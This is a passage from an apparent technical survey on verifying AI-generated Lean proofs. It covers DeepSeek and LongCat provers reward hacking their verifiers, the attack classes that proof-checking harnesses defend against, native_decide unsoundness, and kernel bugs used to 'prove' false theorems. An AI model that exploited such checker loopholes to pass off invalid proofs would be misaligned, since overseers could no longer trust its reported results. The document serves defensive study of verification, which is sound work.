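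The bug affected DeepSeek's results less than the attention it received suggests. According to the revised paper, the small model used the bug to pass several PutnamBench problems, which undermines the 13 extra solutions. On miniF2F, the number of solved problems in one category of the validation set fell from 18 out of 18 to 17. The headline result of 88.9% was for the test set, where none of the published proofs used `apply?`.

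The revision also says that the large model's output doesn't show the behavior. A forum user doubted this because the table with the withdrawn miniF2F proof is headed with the large model's name. The small model is the more likely source of that proof. Ren and colleagues explain that most of the validation results come from an earlier training stage, in which the small model proved the subgoals, and the original table credits all 18 problems in the proof's category to this stage.

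### Whether the model cheated

In training, Ren and colleagues gave each proof a reward of 1 if it passed verification and 0 otherwise. Each step included 32 attempts at each of 256 problems, or 8,192 attempts. With that many attempts, a model can find a loophole by chance and then learn to repeat it. Rute calls this reward hacking and stresses that the term does not imply a devious plan.

Zhu at first thought the combination of `apply?` and a universe error was a coincidence, but he changed his mind because `Cardinal.toNat` had appeared "completely out of the blue" in problems that don't need it. It is therefore fair to say that the model's proofs "exploited a bug". "Cheated" would also suggest that the model recognized the proofs as invalid, and there is no evidence for that. The small model's extra solutions came from the mode without written reasoning, so there is none to examine. Patrick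 Massot, another participant, mainly blamed DeepSeek's pipeline, which never checked that the kernel had accepted the theorem. Rute agreed but pointed out that the Lean community had not settled on a procedure for DeepSeek to follow. His own team had once overlooked something simpler, an axiom of `False`, in its work on the prover Graph2Tac.

A year later, a different prover showed the same behavior on a larger scale. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) describes a harness that checked whether a file compiled and whether the target theorem was unchanged, but let the model edit everything around the theorem. Severe reward hacking followed. The developers wrote a parser that turns each proof into a syntax tree and searches it for forbidden components, then resumed training from step 80 with the repaired reward. On 1,024 training problems, the resulting model produced a higher share of valid proofs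 than the hacking model, which was good at producing files that passed the old checks.

That comparison helps answer a question Chris Bailey had raised about DeepSeek, whether a loophole only inflates the score or also makes the model worse. In LongCat's case it did both. The repair, a parser that searches for forbidden components, can find only those its developers thought of. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026), which uses Lean's compiler to reward a proof search, argues for auditing proofs at the kernel level instead.

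### From the axiom report to comparator

Lean users have four main checks, each of which covers more than the one before if they are used together. This table shows what each stops when used alone:

| Fault | Axiom report | lean4checker | SafeVerify | comparator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cited `sorry` or extra axiom | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Changed meaning of `+` | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Theorem that bypassed the kernel | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
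| Theorem missing, as with `apply?` | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hostile code during the build | No | No | No | Yes |

**The axiom report** can be faked, because a Lean file or one of its imports can redefine the command that prints it. The report would have exposed the DeepSeek proofs. Rute explains in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List* (2025) that the command returns a message that the theorem doesn't exist, so a harness that only searched the output for `sorryAx` would have missed the problem. During the investigation, Zhu also found a separate bug in Lean 4.19 that made the report list no axioms for a theorem that used `sorry`. Lean did show an error for that theorem, so a harness should require both a clean build and a clean report.

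**lean4checker** reads the compiled files that Lean saves to disk and replays their contents through the kernel, which exposes theorems that entered the environment unchecked. It assumes that the files have a valid format, which an attacker could violate, and that nobody has changed the meaning of the statement. It also doesn't check that the file contains the expected theorem, so even an empty file would pass. The DeepSeek proofs passed because the file had no theorem to reject.

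**SafeVerify**, by a developer who posts as GasStationManager, takes two compiled files, one containing the target theorem with `sorry` and the other containing the submission. It replays the submission through the kernel, then checks that the target theorem is there, has the same type and uses only the three standard axioms. When its developer ran it on DeepSeek's miniF2F proofs, it reported that the `apply?` theorem was "not found in submission". It also rejected the proof that √2 = 2, because the submitted statement was actually that 2 equals the identity function applied to 2. Carneiro found that SafeVerify trusts imported files, so a submission could import a second file containing anything. The developer had designed the tool for single-file submissions.

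**comparator** is the official tool, which the Lean Language Reference calls the gold standard. The user writes the statement in a trusted "challenge" file. comparator builds the submission in a sandbox, which limits what the submission's code can do to the rest of the computer, and exports the proof as data. Outside the sandbox, it validates the data, replays the proof through the kernel and compares the theorem with the challenge. The user still has to trust the challenge file, the sandbox, comparator's own code and the kernel. Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that comparator does not address the `apply?` bug. This seems mistaken, because a theorem missing from the export cannot match the challenge.

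Stricter checks take more time. In the discussion that Rute began, Bailey argued that replaying everything, including Mathlib, suits high-profile results but is too slow for a training loop. Rute's compromise is to replay only the new material against a trusted saved copy of the library and run the full check occasionally. SafeVerify's developer would use the safest possible checker in training from the start, because a loophole discovered later can mean that a great deal of computing time was wasted.

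### The FrontierMath Erdős harness

A false success would be especially embarrassing on an open problem, and the models in FrontierMath Erdős have every opportunity to interfere with their own tools. Adamczewski and Bloom give each model full shell access inside a container, an isolated environment with its own copy of Lean. A second container holds a clean copy of Lean and runs comparator. Neither has network access. The paper lists six kinds of attack and the defense against each:

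1. **Altering the tools.** The model can modify its own copy of Lean, Mathlib or the problem file. This achieves nothing, because only the source text of its submission leaves the first container.
2. **Running code during the build.** comparator compiles the submission in a sandbox that tightly restricts where it can write, and computes the verdict outside.
3. **Proving a similar theorem.** The submitted statement must be identical to the trusted one.
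4. **Redefining a term.** Every definition that the statement depends on must also be identical, including those it uses indirectly.
5. **Assuming the result.** comparator allows only the three standard axioms. This rules out `sorry`, and also proofs that rely on compiled code, which add an axiom of their own.
6. **Bypassing the kernel.** comparator replays the whole submission from scratch, so it makes no difference whether the model switched off kernel checking, inserted a theorem directly or used a faulty tactic.

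The second defense also protects the others, because code that could change the verdict would make the remaining comparisons irrelevant. LongCat's parser has to detect an attack in the submitted text, but the harness doesn't. It can let the model try anything in the first container because it doesn't rely on anything that the model's copy of Lean reports. Adamczewski and Bloom still have to trust the sandbox, comparator and the kernel, so a bug in the kernel could let a false proof through.

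## Proofs that rely on compiled code in Lean

comparator accepts only Lean's three standard axioms, and this rule also excludes many correct proofs. In those proofs, Lean has answered a question by compiling and running a program and has recorded the answer as an axiom. The kernel does not repeat the computation, so a wrong answer from the compiled program can lead it to accept a false theorem.

### From `decide` to `native_decide`

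No square number ends in 7. The last digit of n² depends only on the last digit of n, so it is enough to check the numbers from 0 to 9:

```
example : ∀ n : ℕ, n < 10 → n ^ 2 % 10 ≠ 7 := by decide
```

The claim is decidable because Lean has a procedure that tests each n below 10 and returns a proof of either the claim or its negation. The tactic `decide` evaluates this procedure by reduction, replacing functions with their definitions and simplifying until only the answer is left. The kernel then repeats the reduction to confirm the answer.

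The Lean Language Reference describes two variants of `decide`. `decide +kernel` skips the first evaluation and uses only the kernel, which can also unfold definitions that elaboration normally does not. `decide +native`, usually written `native_decide`, runs compiled code instead of using reduction. According to Lean's documentation of the underlying function, Lean compiles the procedure, runs it, checks that the result is `true` and adds an axiom asserting this result. The kernel then only has to derive the claim from the axiom.

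### Computations that are too large for the kernel

With ten squares, the choice between kernel reduction and `native_decide` makes no practical difference, but it matters for the football pool problem. This problem asks how many bets are needed to guarantee that at least one has no more than one wrong result. For eight matches with three possible results each, 486 bets are enough. To prove this, Lean has to check all 6,561 combinations of results. *Formal Foundations and Proof-Carrying Certificates for q-ary Covering Codes in Lean 4* (2026) puts this proof in one file with similar proofs for six and seven matches. Checking the file by kernel reduction took 77.1 minutes and 357 GiB of memory. With `native_decide`, it took 37.7 seconds and 3.75 GiB. The gain varies a lot. For another file in the same project, the checking time only dropped from 103.1 seconds to 57.1 seconds.

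Kernel reduction sometimes doesn't finish. *From Rules to Nash Equilibria* (2026), a Lean analysis of a trading card game, uses `native_decide` directly in 145 of its 2,627 theorems, including all the equilibrium calculations. These calculations loop through matrices with a library function that the kernel cannot reduce efficiently, so `decide` either failed or timed out.

### What a user has to trust

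`native_decide` adds Lean's compiler to the trusted base, along with the runtime, the code that supports a compiled program while it runs. It also adds every annotation that substitutes faster code for a definition. There are three main ones:

- `implemented_by` substitutes another Lean function, without a proof that the two agree.
- `extern` substitutes a function from outside Lean, usually written in C, again without a proof.
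- `csimp` substitutes a function that comes with a proof of equality. Carneiro (2025), in *ofReduceBool and all that*, got around this requirement with a circular proof, which Lean allows in code marked `unsafe`.

Lean's own library needs such annotations because the definition that is easiest to reason about is often slow to run. Other libraries and the file containing the proof can add more. Carneiro therefore argues that users are trusting "an unbounded set of extensions to the compiler" as well as the compiler itself.

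If a substitute disagrees with its definition on even one input, Lean can prove `False`. cmlsharp (2025), in *Array.foldl bug (can prove False with native_decide)*, found such a disagreement in a standard function that combines the elements of an array. The example sums the array 1, 2, 3 with the stop position set to 5, past the end. By definition, the function stops at the end of the array, so the sum is 6. The faster substitute returned the starting value, 0. Reduction proved that the sum was 6 and `native_decide` proved that it was 0, which is a contradiction. A Lean developer posted a fix within an hour. By the next morning, Claude Code had found inputs that made the corrected function crash.

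Compiled code can also return different values for the same input, which a function in Lean's logic never does. *Using `native_decide` to prove False?* (Rute, 2025) began a collection of exploits that includes a function which reads a counter of the work Lean has done so far. Two calls that are equal in the logic return different numbers, and `native_decide` can prove that they differ.

### How Lean reports the assumption

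Before version 4.29.0, the kernel called compiled code through the function `Lean.reduceBool`. Kyle Miller explains how `native_decide` used this function in *Linter for native_decide*, a discussion begun by Rothgang (2025). The tactic first defined a constant for the yes-or-no value of the claim. It then stated a lemma using the axiom `Lean.ofReduceBool`, which says that if `Lean.reduceBool` returns b for a constant a, then a equals b. To check the lemma, the kernel had to evaluate `Lean.reduceBool`, which ran the compiled code.

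The axiom report showed `Lean.ofReduceBool`, but a proof could avoid that axiom by using `Lean.reduceBool` directly. Carneiro (2023) demonstrated this in *soundness bug* with a program that reads a random byte and returns whether it is at least 128. One theorem stated that the program returned `false`, and another that it returned `true`. Both compiled about one time in four, and together they proved `False` with no axioms in the report.

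Lean's developers responded by adding a second axiom, `Lean.trustCompiler`, on which `Lean.reduceBool` depends. It serves only as a marker and states the trivial proposition `True`. The first draft stated `False`, from which anything can be proved, and was changed after Carneiro pointed out that automated tools were using it in proofs.

The marker was not completely reliable either. According to Lean's release notes for version 4.23.0, the axiom report had been ignoring axioms that other axioms refer to, so it could omit `Lean.trustCompiler` for a theorem proved by `native_decide`.

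Large projects were also hard to audit because every computation used the same pair of axioms. Henrik Böving, a Lean developer, defended the tactic `bv_decide`, which uses native evaluation for problems about binary numbers of fixed length, by arguing that it runs only code from Lean's core library, whose substitutions people can review. Carneiro replied that nobody could tell from a finished proof whether `Lean.ofReduceBool` came from `bv_decide` or from something else. He wrote a file that swaps `false` for `true` during compilation, removes the evidence, and defines a tactic named `bv_decide` that exploits the swap. The resulting axiom report looked just like that of a legitimate proof.

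*Heads up* (Breitner, 2026) announced a new design, which arrived in Lean 4.29.0. The kernel no longer calls the compiler. Instead, the tactic runs the program itself and adds a separate axiom for each result. Users can click an axiom's name to see which tactic added it.

| Lean version | Axioms reported for native evaluation |
|---|---|
| Before 4.2.0 | `Lean.ofReduceBool`, or none if the proof uses `Lean.reduceBool` directly |
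| 4.2.0 to 4.28.0 | `Lean.trustCompiler`, usually with `Lean.ofReduceBool` |
| 4.29.0 and later | One axiom per computation, with `_native` in its name |

Lean 4.35.0 removed the old machinery, so in current versions a harness that looks for `Lean.trustCompiler` will miss every proof that relies on compiled code. Searching the source for `native_decide` can also miss these proofs, because an author can write `decide +native` instead. A harness that allows only the three standard axioms rejects them in versions both before and after the change.

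External checkers cannot confirm the computed results because they don't have Lean's compiler. When lean4checker replayed Carneiro's random-byte example, it stopped with an error because it had no compiled version of the program. Other checkers have access only to the axioms. In a discussion begun by Hanson (2026), *Why does the daily Nanoda check allow `Lean.trustCompiler`?*, Robin Arnez points out that to Nanoda, a checker written in Rust, `Lean.trustCompiler` just asserts that `True` is true. Under the new design, a checker can check the rest of the proof, but it must either accept each computed result without checking it or reject the proof.

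### A short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem

In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published a short Lean "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem, with Lean's blue check marks beside it. The company had found the fault behind the "proof" while using GPT-5.6 to try out a new code review method.

The fault was in `String.Pos.Raw.extract`, a low-level function that extracts part of a string. The proof uses it to extract one byte at an enormous position, far beyond the end of the text "a truly marvelous proof". By the function's definition, the result is the empty string, and ordinary evaluation proves this. The compiled version returned the whole text, and `native_decide` added that result as an axiom. Together, the two results imply that an empty string equals a nonempty one, and Lean can prove any statement from this contradiction.

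Trail of Bits stresses that this is not a soundness bug in the kernel, which correctly derived Fermat's Last Theorem from a false axiom. The problem was visible in the axiom report, which listed `flt._native.native_decide.ax_1_1` beside the three standard axioms.

The fault affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. Lean's developers fixed a related memory-safety problem within about three hours of the report, and five days later they removed the mismatch between the definition and the compiled code.

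*From Rules to Nash Equilibria*, published two months earlier, acknowledges that a compiler bug could invalidate all 145 of its native proofs at once, but states that nobody has reported such a bug. This may be true of the kind of arithmetic it discusses, but it was already false for native evaluation in general, because the array bug had produced a proof of `False` the previous December. Carneiro wrote in 2023 that inconsistencies of this kind are much more common than real soundness bugs.

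### Who allows it

In the discussion *Automated verification of native_decide*, begun by GasStationManager (2025), Thomas Bloom asked why Lean has a tactic that can produce false proofs. Kevin Buzzard answered that people also use Lean for fast computation, and that someone who isn't trying to cheat can rely on the results much as people rely on Python. Böving added that the tactic is still fine for someone who writes and runs a procedure without letting anyone else insert code.

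The Lean Language Reference takes a similar position. It describes native evaluation as generally trustworthy inside honest tactics such as `bv_decide`, because the extra trusted code is "still fixed and vetted". It warns that in general use, any disagreement between compiled code and kernel evaluation can lead to an invalid proof. Mathlib does not allow `native_decide`.

People who test AI provers are usually stricter. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend that harnesses forbid or carefully restrict `native_decide`. *ProofEvolve* (2026) rejects any proof that uses it, and applied this rule when screening machine-written proofs for a library of 20,554 theorems. Axiom Math's online proof checker, *verify_proof*, also rejects native evaluation by default, but has a separate option to permit `bv_decide`. Users can allow `native_decide` for a theorem by accepting every axiom whose name fits a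 certain pattern, but Axiom Math advises against this for untrusted code because someone could give a false axiom a matching name.

The manual accepts honest tactics, which is compatible with banning native evaluation in unreviewed AI-generated proofs. In Rute's discussion, the Lean developer Cameron Zwarich said he planned to prioritize the `native_decide` bugs that models trained by reinforcement learning were most likely to encounter.

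No published figures seem to exist for how often provers used `native_decide` before harnesses banned it. GasStationManager named Aristotle, Kimina Prover and Claude Opus 4.5 as systems known to produce proofs that use `native_decide`, and described most uses as harmless, typically small calculations for base cases.

### Getting the same result without the compiler

Small calculations are also the easiest to replace with ordinary proofs. GasStationManager wrote a tool that uses Claude to look for an ordinary proof of each claim that `native_decide` had proved. It eventually succeeded on Aristotle's solutions from the 2025 olympiad and on a few of Kimina Prover's miniF2F proofs. Kim Morrison thought developers should instead turn off `native_decide` in their provers by default, and hoped new automation would soon handle such cases with proofs that the kernel can check.

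A large calculation needs a different design. *A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős–Mollin–Walsh Conjecture below 10^14* (Mian and Siddique, 2026) tests the conjecture that no three consecutive numbers are all powerful. A number is powerful if each of its prime factors occurs at least twice. If the first of three consecutive numbers is even, so is the third, and one of them is not divisible by 4, so it isn't powerful. The search therefore only needs to consider pairs of odd powerful numbers that differ by 2, such as 25 and 27. There are seven such pairs below 10¹⁴, and the number between them is never powerful (26, for example, is 2 × 13).

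A single `decide +kernel` step checked the whole range up to 10⁸ in 12.6 seconds. At 10⁹ the kernel ran short of memory because it keeps the entire expression while reducing it. Mian and Siddique split the range up to 10¹⁴ into 3,204 intervals and had the kernel check each in a separate process. They also wrote their own integer square root, since the kernel could not reduce the library's version. A general theorem shows that the interval checks miss no pair. The checks took about 30 hours of processor time, and the result depends only on the three standard axioms. Uncertified searches provide less assurance but have reached 10²².

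The same approach can work for much larger searches. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (Tomar, 2026) proves that 23 multiplications are the minimum for a standard (bilinear) method of multiplying two 3 × 3 matrices whose entries are 0 or 1, with arithmetic modulo 2. Part of the argument rules out 75,327,600 possible starting points for a method with 22 multiplications. Tomar gives two formal proofs. The first uses `native_decide` for the largest checks, and the second evaluates everything in the kernel.

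Other proposals would make fast evaluation more trustworthy. In *Trusting native_decide*, a discussion begun by Voss (2025), Carneiro suggested allowing only an approved list of substitutions. Verifying the whole compiler would go further, but Böving said in GasStationManager's discussion that Lean's developers did not want to repair proofs every time they changed the compiler. He considered a separate, trusted evaluation engine more realistic. Rute proposed speeding up the kernel, with a formal proof that each improvement is correct. Carneiro noted that adding fast built-in operations to the kernel without such proofs had already introduced two soundness bugs.

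## Bugs in the kernel itself

All the checks described so far rely on the kernel. A soundness bug lets a checker accept a proof of a false statement. One such bug is enough to prove any statement, including Fermat's Last Theorem and its negation, because everything follows from `False`.

A kernel bug doesn't make every existing theorem doubtful, because an honest proof would have to trigger it by accident, and most of the faults below need input that ordinary Lean code never produces. They are mainly a danger when someone, or an AI system in training, is looking for a way to get a false proof accepted. A kernel bug can leave the axiom report clean, whereas the string-slicing fault, which Trail of Bits distinguished from a kernel bug, added a suspicious axiom to the report.

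### Bugs before the Collatz case

According to Carneiro's *Lean4Lean*, nobody reported a soundness bug in Lean 3's kernel during its release history. Lean 4 kept the kernel's C++ code and replaced almost everything else, but it also added kernel features such as built-in arithmetic for large numbers and nested inductive types. These additions introduced soundness bugs, including one in the large-number code in 2022. Rocq has had more such bugs, which Carneiro attributes to the many interacting features in its kernel. With help from Claude Opus 4.6, people have found seven bugs in Rocq and two in Nanoda, an external Lean checker.

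In January 2026 a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem passed SafeVerify. *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, 2026) used an unsafe conversion to relabel the integer −4,294,967,296 as a natural number without changing its representation in memory. The kernel's fast code for comparing natural numbers then gave contradictory results, with the number neither at most 9,223,372,036,854,775,807 nor greater than it. This contradiction let Hanson prove any statement, and the axiom report listed only `propext`.

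SafeVerify and lean4checker missed the problem because they read Lean's compiled files, which preserve the malformed number. The tool comparator first exports the proof as text. The number appeared in that text as 4294967296, an ordinary natural number, and the proof failed. GasStationManager posted a fix for SafeVerify within six hours. SafeVerify already had a rule against unsafe definitions, but it looked for them after replaying the file, and the replay skipped such definitions.

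Participants in the discussion disagreed about whether this was a kernel bug. GasStationManager thought that a kernel with its own arithmetic should implement it robustly. Henrik Böving replied that the kernel assumes it receives only objects built by safe Lean code, and that no kernel can guard against arbitrary data in its own memory. He suspected that Rocq's kernel was vulnerable to similar tricks. He also expected someone to find an exploit involving hash codes, short numbers that the kernel uses to compare expressions quickly.

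On 22 July 2026, Lean 4.32.1 added a check that was missing from the kernel. Patrick Hulin found the bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lean's release notes (2026). A proof of "`False` implies `False`" can take a proof h of `False` as an input and return it. But a finished proof must not contain an h that it doesn't take as an input. The kernel enforced this rule for definitions and theorems but not for `opaque` declarations, whose contents Lean hides from later proofs. An attacker could therefore create an opaque constant of type `False`, as OffSeq's *CVE-2026-72711* describes.

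The attack required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel. Such a program could already cheat in more direct ways, and the attack did not affect comparator.

### The Collatz "disproof"

The Collatz conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and otherwise multiply it by 3 and add 1. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof", produced with AI assistance, that contained no `sorry`. The official kernel and a week-old version of Nanoda both accepted it.

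Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, explained the fault in a postmortem, which skybrian excerpts in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. It involves inductive types, which authors define by listing the ways to build their values. A small example shows where the gap was:

```
inductive Tagged (n : Nat) (α : Type) where
  | mk : α → Tagged n α

inductive Tree where
  | leaf : Tree
  | node : Tagged 5 Tree → Tree
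```

`Tree` is a nested inductive type because its definition uses `Tree` inside another inductive type, `Tagged`. To process it, the kernel replaces `Tagged 5 Tree` with an auxiliary type that has the same constructors. The only constructor, `mk`, stores a tree but not the number n, so the 5 does not appear in the auxiliary type. Because no constructor stores n, it is called a phantom parameter. The kernel checked the auxiliary type but not the expression it had replaced, so an attacker could put a meaningless term in place of the 5.

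The exploit used a metaprogram, a program that runs inside Lean, to send the definition directly to the kernel. Typing such a definition would not trigger the bug, because elaboration checks the arguments and would report an error.

Nanoda did check phantom parameters, but the older version had an unrelated fault. A projection extracts a field from a structure and names the type of structure it expects. The old Nanoda did not check that this name matched the value's actual type. The Collatz proof put a mismatched projection in the phantom position, which the official kernel didn't check, and the old Nanoda accepted it. Jeremy Chen had reported the Nanoda fault independently, and its fix came out a week before anyone reported the Lean bug.

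On 28 July 2026, Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's proof to a short proof of `False` and reported the bug. Lean's developers had a fix an hour later. Joachim Breitner reviewed it, and they released it the same day in Lean 4.32.2. According to Lean's release notes from that day, the exploit also worked against comparator. The bug was therefore more serious than the previous week's, because comparator was the recommended defense against malicious proofs.

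Brossard's security advisory of 2 August, *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (2026), presents a proof that 0 = 1 in Lean 4.31.0, with no axioms and the strictest kernel setting. In his account, the exploit also needs two expressions with the same hash code, so Böving had been right to worry about hashes. Brossard warned that a malicious package could undermine the guarantees of any verified software that used it. The stable release 4.32.2 already had the fix, although Brossard wrote that no stable release did. The bug was added to the CVE register of security flaws on 20 August (Lutra Security, *CVE-2026-72844*, 2026).

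Lean's notes credit Kumar with discovering the bug and Gopinathan with reporting it, but Brossard credits Gopinathan with the discovery and Kumar with the Collatz exploit. The first version fits the dates better, since Kumar's exploit came first. According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, Kumar used the bug "cheekily" to help launch his company, whose product uses Candle, a formally verified proof checker he co-wrote. The false disproof was therefore a demonstration, not a case of a model misleading its user.

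The model's part in combining the two bugs is less clear. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen the report about Nanoda. Breitner suggested that both bugs surfaced at about the same time because models had become strong enough to find them. Brossard quotes de Moura as saying that this is going to keep happening.

### More bugs in August

Lean's developers examined the kernel after the Collatz case, and Lean's release notes of 10 August 2026 list five soundness bugs fixed in version 4.33.0, including the two from July. In one of the other three, which affected users of comparator, the kernel could fail to detect that a type might turn out to be a proposition. Another involved a clash between user-chosen names and names the kernel generates, and the last was in the module system.

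Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then reported three more, which he had found with the company's internal models. Lean's release notes of 21 August 2026 describe how each led to a proof of `False`:

- **Stuck types.** Lean treats all proofs of the same proposition as equal. "Some number is even" has one proof that uses 2 and another that uses 4, so a function that extracted the number from a proof would give 2 = 4. The kernel has to forbid this. To find out whether something was a proposition, it simplified its type and looked at the result. If the simplification got stuck, the kernel concluded that it was not a proposition, and allowed the extraction.
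- **Remembered equalities.** The kernel saved time by grouping expressions that it had found to be equal. If it had matched a with b and b with c, it would then accept a = c without a test. But its equality test sometimes fails on expressions that really are equal, so the answer for a and c could depend on which questions came first. An attacker could use this to make the kernel generate a function whose type disagreed with its computation rule.
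- **Overflowing counters.** Lean counts the references to each object in memory so that it can free the object when nothing uses it. The counter had only 32 bits, so a very large number of references could make it overflow. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could make Lean free an object that was still in use, and then corrupt the kernel's data.

This brings the number of soundness fixes between 22 July and 21 August to eight. The August release also required a newer version of GMP, a library for arithmetic with large numbers, because older versions could give wrong results in rare cases.

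Lean's release notes of 14 September 2026, which cover the same three faults, call OpenAI's work adversarial testing. Max, who co-wrote *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, thinks it is unclear whether the company was looking for all of these bugs or whether its models found some while reward hacking in training. If its models did find some that way, other AI developers' models might also find such bugs without anyone asking them to.

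Lean's developers also added checks that should limit the effects of bugs they haven't found yet. The kernel now verifies the functions it generates for each inductive type, which it previously accepted without checking. It also does not compute numbers larger than 128 MB unless the user raises the limit.

### Are several checkers enough?

In March 2026, de Moura argued that an attacker must defeat every checker at once, which is much harder than defeating one. The Collatz case partly supports him. An attacker cannot just combine separate exploits for two checkers, because each checker examines the whole file and would reject the exploit aimed at the other. Kumar's proof therefore needed two bugs that the same expression could exploit, and the current version of Nanoda would have rejected it.

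But AI assistance made such a combination practical. The combination also worked against a version of Nanoda that had been current a week earlier, so users who rely on a second checker have to keep both checkers up to date.

The stuck-type bug is stronger evidence against relying on two checkers, because it needed no combination. Nanoda had made the same mistake as the official kernel, and both accepted the same bogus proof. This table compares them with Lean4Lean, a checker that Carneiro wrote in Lean:

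| Fault | Official kernel | Nanoda | Lean4Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom parameters | Affected | Not affected, but an older version accepted the Collatz proof | Affected |
| Stuck types | Affected | Affected | Believed unaffected |
| Remembered equalities | Affected | Rejected both known exploits | Not reported |
| Overflowing counters | Affected | Not affected | Runs on the same runtime |

Carneiro ported Lean4Lean's code for inductive types from the official kernel, so it inherited the phantom-parameter bug. Lean4Lean also depends on Lean's compiler and runtime, and a memory fault there could affect it even if its own logic were perfect. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* describes an experimental checker that started as a copy of Nanoda. Because the two may share bugs, a proof that passes both is only slightly more trustworthy than one that passes Nanoda alone.

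Nanoda has neither of Lean4Lean's weaknesses. Chris Bailey wrote it separately and in another language, but separately written checkers can still share a mistake if their authors made the same assumption. This is more likely when the logic has no complete written definition. Thomas, who co-wrote *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, complains that Lean's type theory is partly defined by "whatever the kernel accepts". Anyone writing a new checker may therefore have to consult the official kernel on difficult points, and could copy its errors.

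Checkers are most likely to fail independently if different people write them from a common mathematical definition and they share neither code nor a runtime. None of the four faults in the table is known to have affected the current versions of all three checkers. But before Nanoda's fix in July, all three had a weakness that the Collatz method could exploit.

### Paulson's case for a smaller kernel

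Another response is to give the kernel less to do. Paulson (2026), in *Why not just use Lean?*, argues that a proof assistant doesn't need to build proof terms. He prefers the design Robin Milner invented for the proof assistant LCF in the 1970s, where "theorem" is a protected type in a programming language and only the kernel's functions can create values of that type. One function might take the theorems "A implies B" and "A" and return the theorem "B". Every value of this type must have been derived by the rules of the logic, so the system can discard the steps that led to it.

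HOL Light, which follows this design, has a kernel of about 500 lines, compared with about 8,000 for Lean's. Much of the difference comes from features like inductive types and recursive functions, which Lean's kernel handles with special rules. HOL Light constructs them outside the kernel from simpler principles and proves that they behave correctly. If HOL Light's code for inductive types had a bug like the one in the Collatz case, the construction would fail, but the bug could not produce a false theorem.

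After the Collatz case, Paulson returned to this subject in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on his blog, Machine Logic. He wrote that he was not gloating, since people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too, and another could turn up at any time.

The smaller design has drawbacks. If the system doesn't keep its proof steps, a second checker like Nanoda has nothing to check. Lean's larger kernel can also evaluate programs, which made it possible to check the Erdős–Mollin–Walsh conjecture up to 10¹⁴ without trusting the compiler. A smaller kernel also wouldn't prevent every fault described here. An LCF-style system relies on its programming language to protect the theorem type, so an unsafe conversion like Hanson's could be used to forge a theorem. The counter overflow was in the runtime, so a smaller kernel wouldn't have prevented it.

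### Proving the checker correct

Carneiro wants to prove that a kernel follows the rules of Lean's logic. He wrote the proof checker Lean4Lean in Lean so that he could state and prove theorems about its code. It is a complete checker that can process all of Mathlib, and it takes 20% to 50% longer than the official kernel. He has formalized the core rules of the logic, proved basic facts about them and verified parts of the checker. The work has exposed one soundness bug in the official kernel, which Lean's developers fixed.

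The largest gap is inductive types. Lean4Lean can check them, but Carneiro has not finished formalizing the rules they should obey. The phantom-parameter bug was in this area, so the existing proofs could not rule it out.

Even a finished verification would rest on an assumption, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem Lean cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. In earlier work, Carneiro showed that Lean 3's logic is consistent if standard set theory with additional axioms about very large sets is consistent. The proof doesn't directly cover Lean 4, which changed the rules for nested inductive types and structures.

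Breitner's lean-inductive-models avoids some of these difficulties by translating inductive types into simpler ones, which a checker for a simpler logic could then verify. It caught both of OpenAI's exploits for remembered equalities. Thomas describes it as a step towards translating every Lean declaration in this way.

### The Kernel Arena

Most of the evidence about current checkers comes from testing. The Lean Kernel Arena runs checkers on a shared collection of files, some with valid proofs and others with deliberate errors. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "official* and Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda* give these results:

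| | Official kernel, 4.35.0 | Nanoda |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid files rejected | 97 of 97 | 97 of 97 |
| Valid files accepted | 150 of 150 | 148 of 150 |
| Time to check Mathlib | 33.7 minutes | 16.0 minutes |
| Memory for Mathlib | 9.9 GB | 5.9 GB |

Nanoda, which used four threads in this test, is fast enough that time is not a good reason to skip a second check of an important result. Its two failures on valid files don't affect soundness, and both seem to involve unusual numbering in the file format. Its perfect score on invalid files is slightly less informative than the official kernel's, because the arena counts any failure by Nanoda, including a crash, as a rejection.

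Another 30 files have no agreed answer. The official kernel and Nanoda gave different verdicts on five of these, and neither finished checking two others. Such disagreements show where Lean's logic lacks a settled definition, but they don't prove that either checker is unsound.

The collection of 97 invalid files seems to be growing, since the Lean Kernel Arena page on the experimental copy of Nanoda lists only 49. It includes `nested-unused-param` and `proj-of-stuck-prop`, which, judging by their names, test for the phantom-parameter and stuck-type bugs. Tests like these stop a known bug from returning and help people who write other checkers avoid it. They are less useful for finding new bugs because, as Carneiro points out, soundness bugs tend to occur in situations that the developers never thought to test.

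If a new exploit gets past the checkers, people will have to notice it. Max and Thomas have bet $256 on how quickly they will. Max wins if, within a year, someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that passes comparator but takes at least 48 hours to expose as flawed, even with two or more experienced Lean programmers discussing it. A subtly wrong theorem statement would count, as would a bug in Lean.

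Max expects training to produce models that can deceive both the kernel and human reviewers. Thomas also expects more soundness bugs, but he thinks exploits are fragile and that Lean offers many ways to inspect a suspicious proof. For example, printing the malformed definition from the Collatz proof as ordinary Lean code and trying to compile it would produce an error before the definition reached the kernel.

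## Certificates for SAT and SMT solver results

SAT and SMT solvers take only a formula as input, while a proof assistant also needs a proof from a person or program. Some of the largest computer proofs depend on these solvers' answers.

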